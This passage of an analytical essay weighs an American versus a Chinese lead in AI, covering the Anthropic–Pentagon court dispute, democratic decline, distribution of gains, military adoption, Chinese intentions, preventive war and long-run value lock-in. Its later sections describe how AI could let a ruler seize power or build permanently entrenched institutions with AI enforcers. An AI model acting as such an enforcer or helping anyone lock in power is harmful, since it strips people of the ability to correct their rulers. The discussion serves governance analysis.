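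In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

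For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in military work, but Lin's ruling against the wider measures remains in effect. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the panel's ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

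Supporters of a Western lead can take some comfort from the fact that Anthropic publicly refused its government's demand, sued, and won a large part of its case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges and from employees of two of Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI and Google. It is hard to imagine this in China. When Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in October 2020, the authorities stopped the stock market listing of his company Ant Group within two weeks. He disappeared from public view for about three months, and no court heard his side.

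But the dispute also showed that a company's refusal is a weak safeguard. The Pentagon could turn to suppliers that accepted its terms, so one company's refusal would stop it only if the others refused too. The two restrictions covered the tools that someone seizing power would want, and the government tried to severely damage the company that insisted on them. Lin issued a temporary order earlier, but her final ruling came six months after the ban, and someone using AI to take power might need much less time than that.

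The Pentagon also had a serious argument about democracy. If Anthropic's executives can decide what the military may do, they have a power that voters never gave them. Amodei accepts that military decisions belong to the government, and he lists AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to gain power. It would be better for Congress to set the limits, since its limits would bind every supplier and president, and voters could change them.

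### What the limits might be

Amodei generally thinks democracies should use AI to defend themselves in every way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic rivals. He would entirely rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He is less strict about autonomous weapons and AI military strategists, because democracies may need them against autocracies. But he worries that a handful of people could control an army of drones.

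American law leaves room for much of what Amodei fears. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but he thinks it would probably allow the government to record every conversation on public streets. Until recently nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out who was loyal. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, yet federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one.

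Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes four laws:

1. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, perhaps with judges or a legal panel holding an off switch.
2. The government could never use such weapons inside the country, and ideally neither could the police.
3. Agencies could no longer buy data from brokers for bulk surveillance.
4. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government was using against them.

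The first proposal could make democracy safer than it is now. Judges currently depend on people to enforce their rulings, and those people may side with the president, whereas weapons that reliably obeyed the courts would enforce rulings against him. But whoever trains and updates the weapons could remove that obedience, so the president must not have sole control of the training and updates. The proposals also protect Americans much more than the foreigners whom an American government might watch or attack.

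The White House has chosen a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord might help to restrain a reckless company, and outside auditors could help to find hidden loyalties if they got enough access. But it does almost nothing to restrain a president, because nobody can enforce it in court and Trump said that he would choose the person to oversee it.

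### The state of American democracy

American institutions were already weakening before AI could replace many of the people they depend on. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, asks thousands of experts to rate countries and combines their answers into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1. Its *Democracy Report 2026* records a 24% fall in the American score in one year, from about 0.75 to 0.57, and a drop from 20th to 51st place out of 179 countries. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem classifies the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, meaning that it has real elections but weaker limits on the government between them.

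The worst declines were in civil rights, freedom of expression, and Congress's ability to restrain the president. V-Dem's measures of elections hardly changed. This is worrying because, between elections, those weakened checks would have to stop a president from misusing AI. But it also means that voters can probably still reverse the damage. In 2023, Polish voters removed a government that had spent eight years weakening the courts.

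Experts' ratings partly reflect their mood, and most American political scientists dislike Trump. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) used more objective measures of democracy around the world, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of the global decline that experts had reported. But their data end before Trump's second term, and events such as the government's treatment of Anthropic are evidence of decline that doesn't depend on experts' mood. The true decline may be smaller than 24%, but a decline of zero would be surprising.

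### Who would get the gains

A country could also remain formally democratic while a few rich people took nearly all the benefits of AI. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 1% of American households own almost a third of household wealth, and the poorest half own about 2.5%. Private shareholders own the leading laboratories. Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about 2% of America's GDP, and that Elon Musk, with roughly $700 billion, has already passed that share. He can imagine AI and chip companies worth $30 trillion and personal fortunes in the trillions. He also worries that the very rich could control policy once the economy no longer depends on most people's work.

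China may not be more equal than the United States. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The World Bank puts it at about 0.36 for China and 0.42 for the United States, but China's statistics bureau, using a different method, has reported about 0.47. So the case that Chinese AI would share wealth more evenly depends more on what the party would do in future than on what it has done so far.

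Americans who want a larger share can vote for one. Retired people are a useful test of this, because politicians need their votes even though the economy mostly doesn't depend on their work. The average retired worker receives about $2,000 a month from Social Security, the public pension. Without it, almost four in ten older Americans would be below the official poverty line, compared with about one in ten now. In China, many old people in the countryside get a pension of little more than the minimum of about $20 a month, although retired city employees get far more. The United States is about six times richer per person, which explains only part of the gap between its pensions and those in rural China.

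However, today's pensioners paid into the system when they worked, and voters may feel less obliged to people who never had a job. Rich people also have disproportionate political influence. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy questions and found that average Americans' views had almost no effect on policy after controlling for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agree on about 90% of the questions, and that the rich win only about 53% of the time when the two groups disagree. If the critics are right, ordinary voters have a good deal of power now, but they might have less if people made rich by AI funded most political campaigns.

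Leaders of AI labs have published plans for sharing the gains. Amodei suggests insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job and, if many people permanently lose their jobs, a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or investment profits. In 2021, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed that the government take 2.5% of the value of large companies and private land each year and share it among all adults. He thought this could pay each adult $13,500 a year within a decade. Applied only to Amodei's figure of $30 trillion for AI-related companies, the same tax would raise $750 billion, or about $2,800 for each American adult, which would help but would not be enough to live on.

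Like most of the Chinese leaders' promises, these plans are weak evidence of intent because they are easy to announce and not binding. Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be stronger evidence if they do it, but the donors would still decide who benefits. OpenAI's history suggests that voluntary limits may not last. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised everything beyond that to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and left the non-profit with a stake of about 26%. The stake may still be worth a fortune, but if AI became as valuable as OpenAI hopes, the non-profit would have received much more under the old arrangement.

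Power is also more divided in the United States. States can pass their own laws, as California and New York have done for the most advanced AI, and rival companies can expose one another's failures. None of this guarantees a fair outcome, but an American government that tried to keep AI's gains for a few people would have to defeat opponents who can organise legally.

### How much of the difference has to last

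The United States is still far more democratic than China. Its score on V-Dem's index has fallen to 0.57, but that is much closer to Denmark's score of about 0.88 than to China's of about 0.04. If the American score kept falling by 24% a year, it would take almost ten years to reach China's level. Nothing suggests that it will fall so steadily, but many people in the AI industry expect transformative AI well within ten years.

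The case for a Western lead requires that voters can remove their leader, and that the people and machines that carry weapons stop obeying him once he is voted out. The United States could meet both conditions while being less democratic than it was in 2024. It also helps if no single group controls all the best AI.

Suppose q is the chance that an American lead ends with one person or a small group seizing power. The value of an American lead is then

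V(US) = (1 − q) × V(democratic) + q × V(seized).

If American autocracy would be as bad as a Chinese lead, a 30% chance of it removes 30% of the advantage of an American lead. A higher chance shrinks the advantage further, but can make it negative only if American autocracy would be worse than a Chinese lead. For example, if a democratic American lead is worth 100, a Chinese lead 50 and a seized American one 30, the Chinese lead is better once the chance of seizure is above about 71%. Someone who broke the law to take power might well be more ruthless than officials who rose through an established party. But he would rule people used to speaking freely, and he would have no ruling party like China's to help him control them.

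The chance that an American lead would escape democratic control (q) also depends on how the United States pursues that lead. A single secret national project might develop the strongest AI sooner than competing companies would, but it would give a few people exclusive access to it. Suppose the project cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 10% but raised q from 10% to 20%. The chance of a democratic American lead would stay at 72% (80% × 90% without the project, 90% × 80% with it).

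## What a leading China could and would do abroad

The effect of a Chinese lead in AI on people outside both countries would depend on how much it let China do abroad and how China's leaders chose to use it.

### How quickly a lead becomes power

Anthropic expects better AI to shift the military balance quickly. It argues that when a model gets better at finding software flaws, choosing targets or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can deploy the new skill "in weeks, not years". Its example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure.

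Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the shift would take decades. He replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic's source for "weeks" was a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, where he believes people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which are useful almost everywhere, and found that all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons.

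Factories show why this can take so long. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly 20 years after the first power stations opened. Many owners had replaced a steam engine with one large motor, which gained them little. Productivity rose quickly only in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building. Ding sees early signs of the same problem with AI. When three engineers at OpenAI built a product without writing any code by hand, they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising the AI, and for a while they spent every Friday cleaning up its mistakes. An army would have to reorganise the work of hundreds of thousands of people in a similar way.

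Anthropic can only be right if a new capability works like a software update for equipment the armed forces already own, and commanders trust it after brief testing. That is plausible for hacking, which needs little more than computers and an internet connection. Ding's view depends on AI continuing to need people and organisations that adapt slowly, which is plausible for an army, since it needs factories to build its drones and soldiers who know when the software will fail. One reader objected that Ding hadn't taken seriously the chance of AI improving massively in a short time. If AI could redesign the factory and run the supply depot itself, far fewer people would have to adapt and the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how AI spreads, though somebody would still have to build the machines.

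The dispute determines how much a few months' lead is worth. Suppose the leader develops a capability L months before its rival, and then takes T₁ months to put it to use while the rival takes T₂. The leader has it in the field earlier by

L + T₂ − T₁ months.

If L is eight months and both sides need one month, the leader stays eight months ahead. If the leader instead needs ten years and the rival needs eight, the rival finishes 16 months earlier, despite starting eight months later.

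So Ding thinks it matters more who adopts AI well than who invents it. Amodei has argued that China could direct more talent and money to military uses even if the two countries' models were equally good, but Ding thinks China adopts new technology badly. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and his research suggests that its army and industry share technology, facilities and staff less efficiently than America's do. However, China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and robots are closer than cloud computing to what a war would require.

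Nuclear weapons limit what either country could do with a lead in AI. China has about 600 warheads and the United States has several thousand. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing could get through. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. If he is right, a lead might help China blockade Taiwan or break into foreign networks, but it wouldn't let China dictate to the United States. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would be much more exposed.

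### Two readings of China's aims

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese Communist Party to use superintelligence to impose its rule on the world. The forum post *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* objects that this looks like a crude analogy with the Soviet Union, and that China may want little beyond its own security and the territory it considers Chinese. China scholars debate the same question more carefully.

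Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that China has large ambitions. He collected party documents, such as leaders' memoirs, collected works, and speeches to officials and ambassadors, and gave the most weight to the most authoritative. He looked for changes in the official wording on strategy, then checked whether China's military, economic and diplomatic behaviour had changed at the same time.

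Doshi found three phases in China's strategy. After the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, China's leaders saw the United States as their main threat and quietly tried to weaken its influence in Asia. After the 2008 financial crisis, they thought America was declining and began to build their own dominance in the region. From about 2016, with Brexit and Trump's election, they extended the effort to the whole world. One of his best examples is the navy, which first bought mines, missiles and submarines to keep American ships away, and later put more into aircraft carriers and landing ships, which are better for controlling distant places. But a country that was growing richer and trading more would probably have bought bigger ships anyway, so the change in equipment is only moderate evidence of a plan to displace the United States.

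Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used computer-assisted text analysis on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, drawing on People's Daily and the party magazine Qiushi. They focused on the expressions "struggle", "the East is rising and the West is declining", and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China's leaders care mostly about staying in power, borders and sovereignty, and trade. These aims are old, since nearly all of China's present claims go back at least to the 19th century. They have stayed limited even as the economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

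In Pearls and Irritations' *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, the same three scholars point out that when Xi describes the East as rising, he often adds that China doesn't intend to change or replace the United States. They read the phrase as a description of the world rather than a goal. They also think that China built its Belt and Road projects, such as foreign ports and railways, to use its spare construction capacity and win support for its claim to Taiwan, and that it had little interest in spreading its political system.

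One objection is that a government planning to dominate the world would also deny it. Kang and his co-authors reply that the party teaches these statements to its own schoolchildren, so they at least show what it wants its people to believe. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article defending the study, adds that a message repeatedly taught to 1.4 billion people becomes hard to contradict. Gruffydd-Jones (2026) answers in *Correspondence* that the party may not itself believe what it wants people to believe. A reader of the newsletter made a similar point, using the example of Imperial Japan, which conquered much of Asia while talking about a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free the region from Western imperialism.

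Other critics question the counting. In a letter printed in Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that searching for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing uses when it attacks America. China's national security white paper of May 2025, for example, blames "some countries" for tariff and technology wars without naming any. People's Daily is also a doubtful guide to how inward-looking the leadership is. After 2013 the number of articles it published on foreign affairs each year fell from more than 14,000 to fewer than 7,000, even as China was becoming more active abroad.

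Ghiselli and Hall add that stable goals can still become more dangerous, because China takes more risks now that it has more power. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* also distinguishes China's goals, which have hardly changed since 1949, from its tactics. A leader who has always wanted Taiwan but could never take it might try once AI improved his chances, even if his goals had not changed.

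A defensive motive might not make much difference either. In *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, Scobell and He (2026) think China's leaders have no master plan for world domination and act mostly from fear that the United States wants to break up their country and end the party's rule. Much of the Chinese public shares part of this fear; in a 2024 Tsinghua University survey, 87.5% of respondents thought America's goal was to contain China's development. A government this frightened might stop once it felt safe, but it might also decide that it could never be safe while a rival had superintelligence or while Chinese people could read a free press from abroad.

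The evidence that China has a detailed plan to rule the world is weak, and the evidence that it would leave other countries alone is only slightly better. Kang and his co-authors are right that greater power hasn't yet led China to make new territorial claims. But China has never been strong enough to ignore the United States, and a country's ambitions sometimes grow after its power does. The United States had the world's largest economy by about 1890 but few overseas possessions. Within a decade it had fought Spain and taken the Philippines.

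### Autocracy and aggression

In Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, Nathan Robinson argues that people like Amodei are wrong to focus on autocracy, which describes how a government treats its own people. He says foreigners should care about whether a government is aggressive, and he thinks the United States is much more dangerous than China by that standard. He cites the Vietnam War, the governments America has overthrown, the wars after the September 11 attacks, and Trump's seizure of Venezuela's president and threats to take Greenland.

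The American record is as long as he suggests. Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft (2022) counted nearly 400 American military interventions between 1776 and 2019, more than a quarter of them since the Cold War, although their list includes threats and shows of force as well as wars. Lindsey O'Rourke (2018) found that the United States tried to replace foreign governments 70 times between 1947 and 1989, 64 of them in secret. Researchers at Brown University estimate that American wars since 2001 have directly killed more than 900,000 people. China last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. The war lasted about a month and killed tens of thousands of people.

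China has been restrained partly because it was weak. For most of this period it couldn't have sent an army to another continent, while the United States could send one almost anywhere. America has also used force to defend other countries, as in South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1991, and several of China's neighbours want American forces nearby. These points reduce the difference between the two records but don't reverse it.

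Taiwan is the hardest case for Robinson's argument. About 23 million people live there under a government they elect, and China has never ruled out taking the island by force. Kang and his co-authors treat Taiwan as a special case because other countries have agreed, at least diplomatically, that it is Chinese. That overstates the agreement, since the United States only "acknowledges" China's position and has never endorsed it. In polling reported by Taipei Times (2026), only 7.2% of Taiwanese favoured unification now or eventually, while 59.8% wanted independence or to keep the present arrangement indefinitely.

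China would prefer to get Taiwan without a war. Griffith University's *Half right, all wrong* describes China's usual approach as a mixture of economic incentives, political pressure and coercion that stops short of fighting. AI could make such coercion more effective, for instance by helping China shut down Taiwan's power or flood its elections with convincing lies. AI might therefore reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk that Taiwan loses its democracy.

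Hong Kong is the best guide to what might follow. Ash Center (2022) uses Hong Kong to assess the risks to Taiwan, and explains that China's leader Deng Xiaoping meant the formula "one country, two systems" for both places. In a treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own system and freedoms for 50 years from 1997. After huge protests in 2019, China imposed a national security law that ended organised opposition. In 2024 a court jailed 45 democrats, some for as long as ten years, over an unofficial primary election. Hong Kong is still rich, and its life expectancy is among the highest in the world. In a Chinese-led world that resembled it, most people would live comfortably, but nobody would be free to organise to change the government.

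In the South China Sea, China has been aggressive on a smaller scale. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that its claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis, and China rejected the ruling. Xi said at the White House in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands, but it later put missiles there. Chinese ships regularly ram Philippine vessels or hit them with water cannon. Kang and his co-authors point out that other claimants have also built on disputed reefs and that none of this threatens any country's existence. Still, the broken promise over the Spratlys, though a minor matter, is a reason to doubt China's promises on larger ones.

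Robinson is right that autocracies needn't be aggressive, but some kinds are more aggressive than others. Jessica Weeks, in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), found that autocrats who had to answer to civilian colleagues in their party started conflicts about as rarely as democracies did. Military rulers and unrestrained dictators started more. China fitted the peaceful kind well under Xi's two predecessors, but has fitted it less well since he ended term limits and purged many of his generals. If AI let a ruler do without his colleagues' support, it would push his country further towards the more aggressive kind, and so would an American president who escaped the control of Congress.

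A dominant power's internal politics also matters to foreigners because that power may change how they are governed. After 1945 the United States occupied West Germany and Japan and left them as democracies. It also helped install dictators in Guatemala and Chile. China has less of a record outside the territory it claims, but inside that territory the party has not tolerated a competing centre of power for long.

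### Why good intentions may not reassure anyone

Even if Kang and his co-authors are entirely right about China's present leaders, many scholars of international relations would say that other governments still couldn't rely on that assessment. Sebastian Rosato argued in "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" (2015) that intentions exist only in leaders' minds, where outsiders can't observe them. Speeches, military spending and even a democratic system are indirect evidence, and he thinks a government with bad intentions could usually produce the same evidence as one with good intentions. Leaders can also change their minds, or lose office to someone with different plans.

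Rosato's critics replied that governments do sometimes learn a good deal about one another. Andrew Kydd pointed to Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and cut their numbers in Eastern Europe. Those sacrifices were good evidence that he didn't plan to conquer Western Europe, and Western governments were right to become less afraid. So governments can learn something about each other's intentions, but it takes sacrifices like these and usually several years. A fast race to superintelligence might not leave time for either.

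In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asked why governments fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that a rising power can't make a believable promise about how it will use strength it doesn't yet have. This problem would also remain even if everyone's intentions were known. China might sincerely promise today to respect everyone's independence after it reaches superintelligence, but once it had, nobody could punish it for breaking that promise. Xi is 73, so a successor might be the one who has to keep it. An American promise has the same weakness, and the president changes at least every eight years.

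### When a lead becomes a reason for war

A country that can't trust such a promise may prefer to fight before it falls too far behind. Let p be its chance of winning a war now, c the cost of fighting, and s the share of what it values that it expects to keep if it waits and lets the other side pull ahead. Measured on a scale from 0 to 1, war looks better than waiting when

p − c > s.

With even odds and war losses of 0.2, a country would gain 0.3 on average from fighting. It would attack if it expected to keep only 0.1 by waiting, but would wait if it thought the leader would leave it mostly alone, so that s was 0.7. The larger the leader's expected lead, the less could stop it from taking everything, and the more s depends on whether the other country trusts it.

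Fear of falling behind has contributed to wars. In 1914 some German generals wanted to fight Russia soon, because Russia's army and railways would be much stronger by 1917. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

Nuclear weapons make c, the losses from war, far higher. If c is 0.9, even certain victory is worth only 0.1, so waiting is better almost no matter who wins the AI race. Rendall and his co-authors give other reasons to doubt that the race would lead to preventive war: many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres might fail to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But they think this could change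 if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union put missiles near its coast.

AI also makes it easier to misjudge who would win a war. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't see how good a rival's secret model is or whether it has already broken into their command systems. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments might therefore go to war with each side expecting to win. Limited attacks are another danger, because sabotaging a data centre can seem low-risk but provoke retaliation.

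A crisis could easily start over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. American export controls already keep many of these chips from China, so China would lose less than the United States if a war destroyed the factories. If China were falling behind in AI, this would give it one more reason to risk a war, although a war would still be terrible for its economy.

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage in AI to deter aggression. It might if China's leaders believed that the United States would leave them in power, but Scobell and He's evidence suggests that they believe the opposite, which makes their s very low. American leaders would be just as frightened of a large Chinese lead. Whichever country leads, its advantage can provoke an attack while it is still growing, even if it would deter one once complete. This added risk of war counts against any policy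 meant to widen the American lead, and it is one reason some analysts favour an agreement between the two governments.

### Whether a lead spreads a form of government

A leading China might make the world more autocratic even without conquering anyone. Seva Gunitsky found in *Aftershocks* (2017) that sudden shifts in power among the strongest countries tended to change governments elsewhere. Democracy spread after American victories in 1918 and 1945 and again after the Soviet collapse. Fascism gained followers as Germany recovered in the 1930s, and communism spread after the Soviet Union's victory in 1945. The winners imposed some of these governments by force and supported others with money and weapons, and people in many countries copied whatever seemed to be working.

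Anthropic worries in particular about exports of surveillance technology. "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" (2023), by Martin Beraja and his colleagues, found 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition, compared with 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years when they had unrest, but not more likely to buy from the United States. Countries that imported Chinese systems during unrest also tended to have less fair elections afterwards.

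It isn't clear that the cameras were the cause. A government that has decided to crush its opponents will probably both buy surveillance systems and rig elections. Ding doubts that the technology does much to turn countries autocratic. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare the fear that it does to the old American hope that the internet would make every country democratic. The internet didn't make China, Russia or Iran democratic, and they see no reason why Chinese networks should increase repression in countries that haven't already chosen autocracy.

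Their point is stronger for stable democracies than for countries between democracy and autocracy. Norway could install Chinese cameras and wouldn't start arresting opposition politicians. But many governments would like to repress people and lack the means, and cheap surveillance would help them. China isn't the only supplier. Governments have also bought the Israeli spyware Pegasus, and American companies are building enormous AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy.

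Buyers can also modify Chinese models that they can download. The American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to remove its censorship before offering it to customers. This would be much harder if the best Chinese AI ran only on servers in China. A government that relied on those servers for its hospitals and army would have little power to refuse Beijing's demands.

The party seems to have little desire to make other countries copy it. In an interview with the three scholars in *Transcript*, Kuo (2025) summarised the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss's argument that China mostly wants a world in which its own autocracy is safe. But a dictator who helps China at the United Nations and recognises its claim to Taiwan is useful to it whatever he does at home. If AI could replace his police and soldiers, China could keep him in power indefinitely by renting him the systems. The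 United States could do the same for friendly dictators, and it has supported many. Objections from American voters and newspapers have occasionally changed policy, as when Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986 over President Reagan's veto.

### What people elsewhere prefer

Large surveys give some idea of how citizens of other countries, like Tomás B., view the two powers, and their opinions have shifted sharply towards China.

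In Gallup's 2025 surveys of more than 130 countries, a median of 36% of people approved of China's leadership and 31% approved of America's. Two years earlier the United States had led by 41% to 30%. The Democracy Perception Index, an annual survey for the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, scores each country by subtracting the share of people who view it negatively from the share who view it positively. In its 2025 edition, which covered 100 countries, America's score fell from +22 to −5, while China scored +14.

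The Pew Research Center's results from spring 2025 were better for the United States. Across 25 countries, a median of 36% had a favourable view of China and 54% an unfavourable one, while opinions of the United States were about evenly divided. Pew surveys more rich democracies and fewer poor countries than the other two, which probably explains much of the difference. But in ten rich countries that Pew surveys regularly, favourable views of the United States fell from 51% to 35% in a year, while those of China rose from 23% to 32%.

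These changes happened too quickly to reflect a new judgement about the two political systems. Most of the fall in America's ratings followed Trump's return to office, and much of it might reverse under another president. People can also approve of a country without wanting to be ruled by it. Someone in Kenya may like China because it built a railway there and has never threatened him, but still prefer American courts if he had to live under one country's law. When Gallup asks people who want to emigrate where they would like to go, far more name the United States than China.

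Pew also asked people in the same 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, which is much closer to the question Tomás B. had in mind. A median of 37% trusted the United States, 27% trusted China, and 53% trusted the European Union, although it has no company at the frontier.

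## Moral change and lasting rule over the long run

Opinions of China and the United States have shifted a great deal in two years, and both governments could change much more in 50 years. Some analysts therefore care more about whether anyone could later correct the leading country's mistakes than about how it would behave in the first decades of its lead.

Suppose a government does h units of harm a year, and each year there is a chance c that someone puts a stop to it. The harm then lasts 1/c years on average, so the expected total is

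h / c.

A brutal government that does ten units of harm a year and has a 5% chance of ending each year will do 200 units of harm on average before it ends. A much milder one that does one unit a year but has only a 0.01% chance of ending each year will do 10,000. No government in history has been that secure, but AI might make one so.

### How rule could become permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They use "lock-in" to mean the point after which a society's important features are very unlikely to change.

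Such an institution would need a detailed record of what its founders wanted. Writing is a poor way to keep one, because readers can't ask the writers about new situations. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technology creates, for example. But an AI system that had discussed hundreds of difficult cases with the founders could judge new ones as they would have.

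Keeping several copies would protect this record from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001% of the time. Storing the copies in different places would also protect the record from earthquakes and fires.

The AI systems might also change their goals as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also ask many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. Voting removes random drift, but it wouldn't help if a new argument persuaded every copy. The institution would have to keep its systems away from such arguments, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that an extreme version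 of this would mean halting progress in philosophy.

AI enforcers wouldn't grow old or need successors. If the institution also began with overwhelming economic and military power, it could build many more loyal AI systems than its opponents had. It would need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, organising a rival power, or escaping into space.

All this describes what would be possible if people first solved alignment, and the three say little about how likely anyone is to bring about lock-in. They think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be feasible unless it meets aliens, but they can't rule out every source of drift. Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called it one of the weakest points of his case. A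 bad government that lasted only 1,000 years would still be a disaster, though, and it would be much easier to build.

### How dictatorships have ended

Past dictatorships lacked nearly all of these protections. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Francisco Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977. Mao died in September 1976, and his successors arrested his widow and her allies within a month. By the end of 1978, Deng Xiaoping was dismantling much of Mao's economic system. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was the biggest source of ideological change in both communist China and the Soviet Union. He also thinks Soviet officials lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

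*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), a forum essay by OscarD, a researcher in international AI governance, seems to describe a future in which the party's values stay much as they are now. A commenter called titotal objected that the worldview of China's leaders had changed massively several times in a century, and that AI might change it again, perhaps by giving Chinese people more free time to discuss moral philosophy. OscarD answered that rulers could use superintelligence to lock in their values, which would then change only if the rulers allowed it.

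Ageing may be less important than these examples suggest. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and his co-authors cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The difference is small because coups, revolts and wars remove so many dictators first. If AI prevented those, old age might be the main thing left to end a dictator's rule, and better medicine might delay even that.

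Democracies can correct mistakes through regular elections, but a very fast AI transition would give them fewer chances to do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. A four-year presidential term would then contain at least 40 years' worth of progress. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that America would get a couple of chances to change direction radically before anything became permanent, while China might get none. A couple of chances would be much better than none, but voters would have to recognise a mistake almost as soon as their government made it.

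### A comfortable future and the best one

OscarD isn't American, and he wondered whether he preferred an American lead only because he had American friends. He concluded that life in a future led by the CCP might be fairly good for the average person, and perhaps somewhat freer than in China today. But he was far from confident that secure rulers would repress people less. His main objection was that such a future would still miss most of the value it could have had.

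OscarD argues that the best futures may be very different from anything people now imagine, and that reaching them will take a lot more moral change. In recent centuries, people have come to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. He thinks most of these changes began in the West, and that open societies are better at taking strange new ideas seriously. If there are moral truths to discover, they probably don't match the current doctrine of any party. If there aren't, he thinks most people would still prefer the results of a process that included many points of view.

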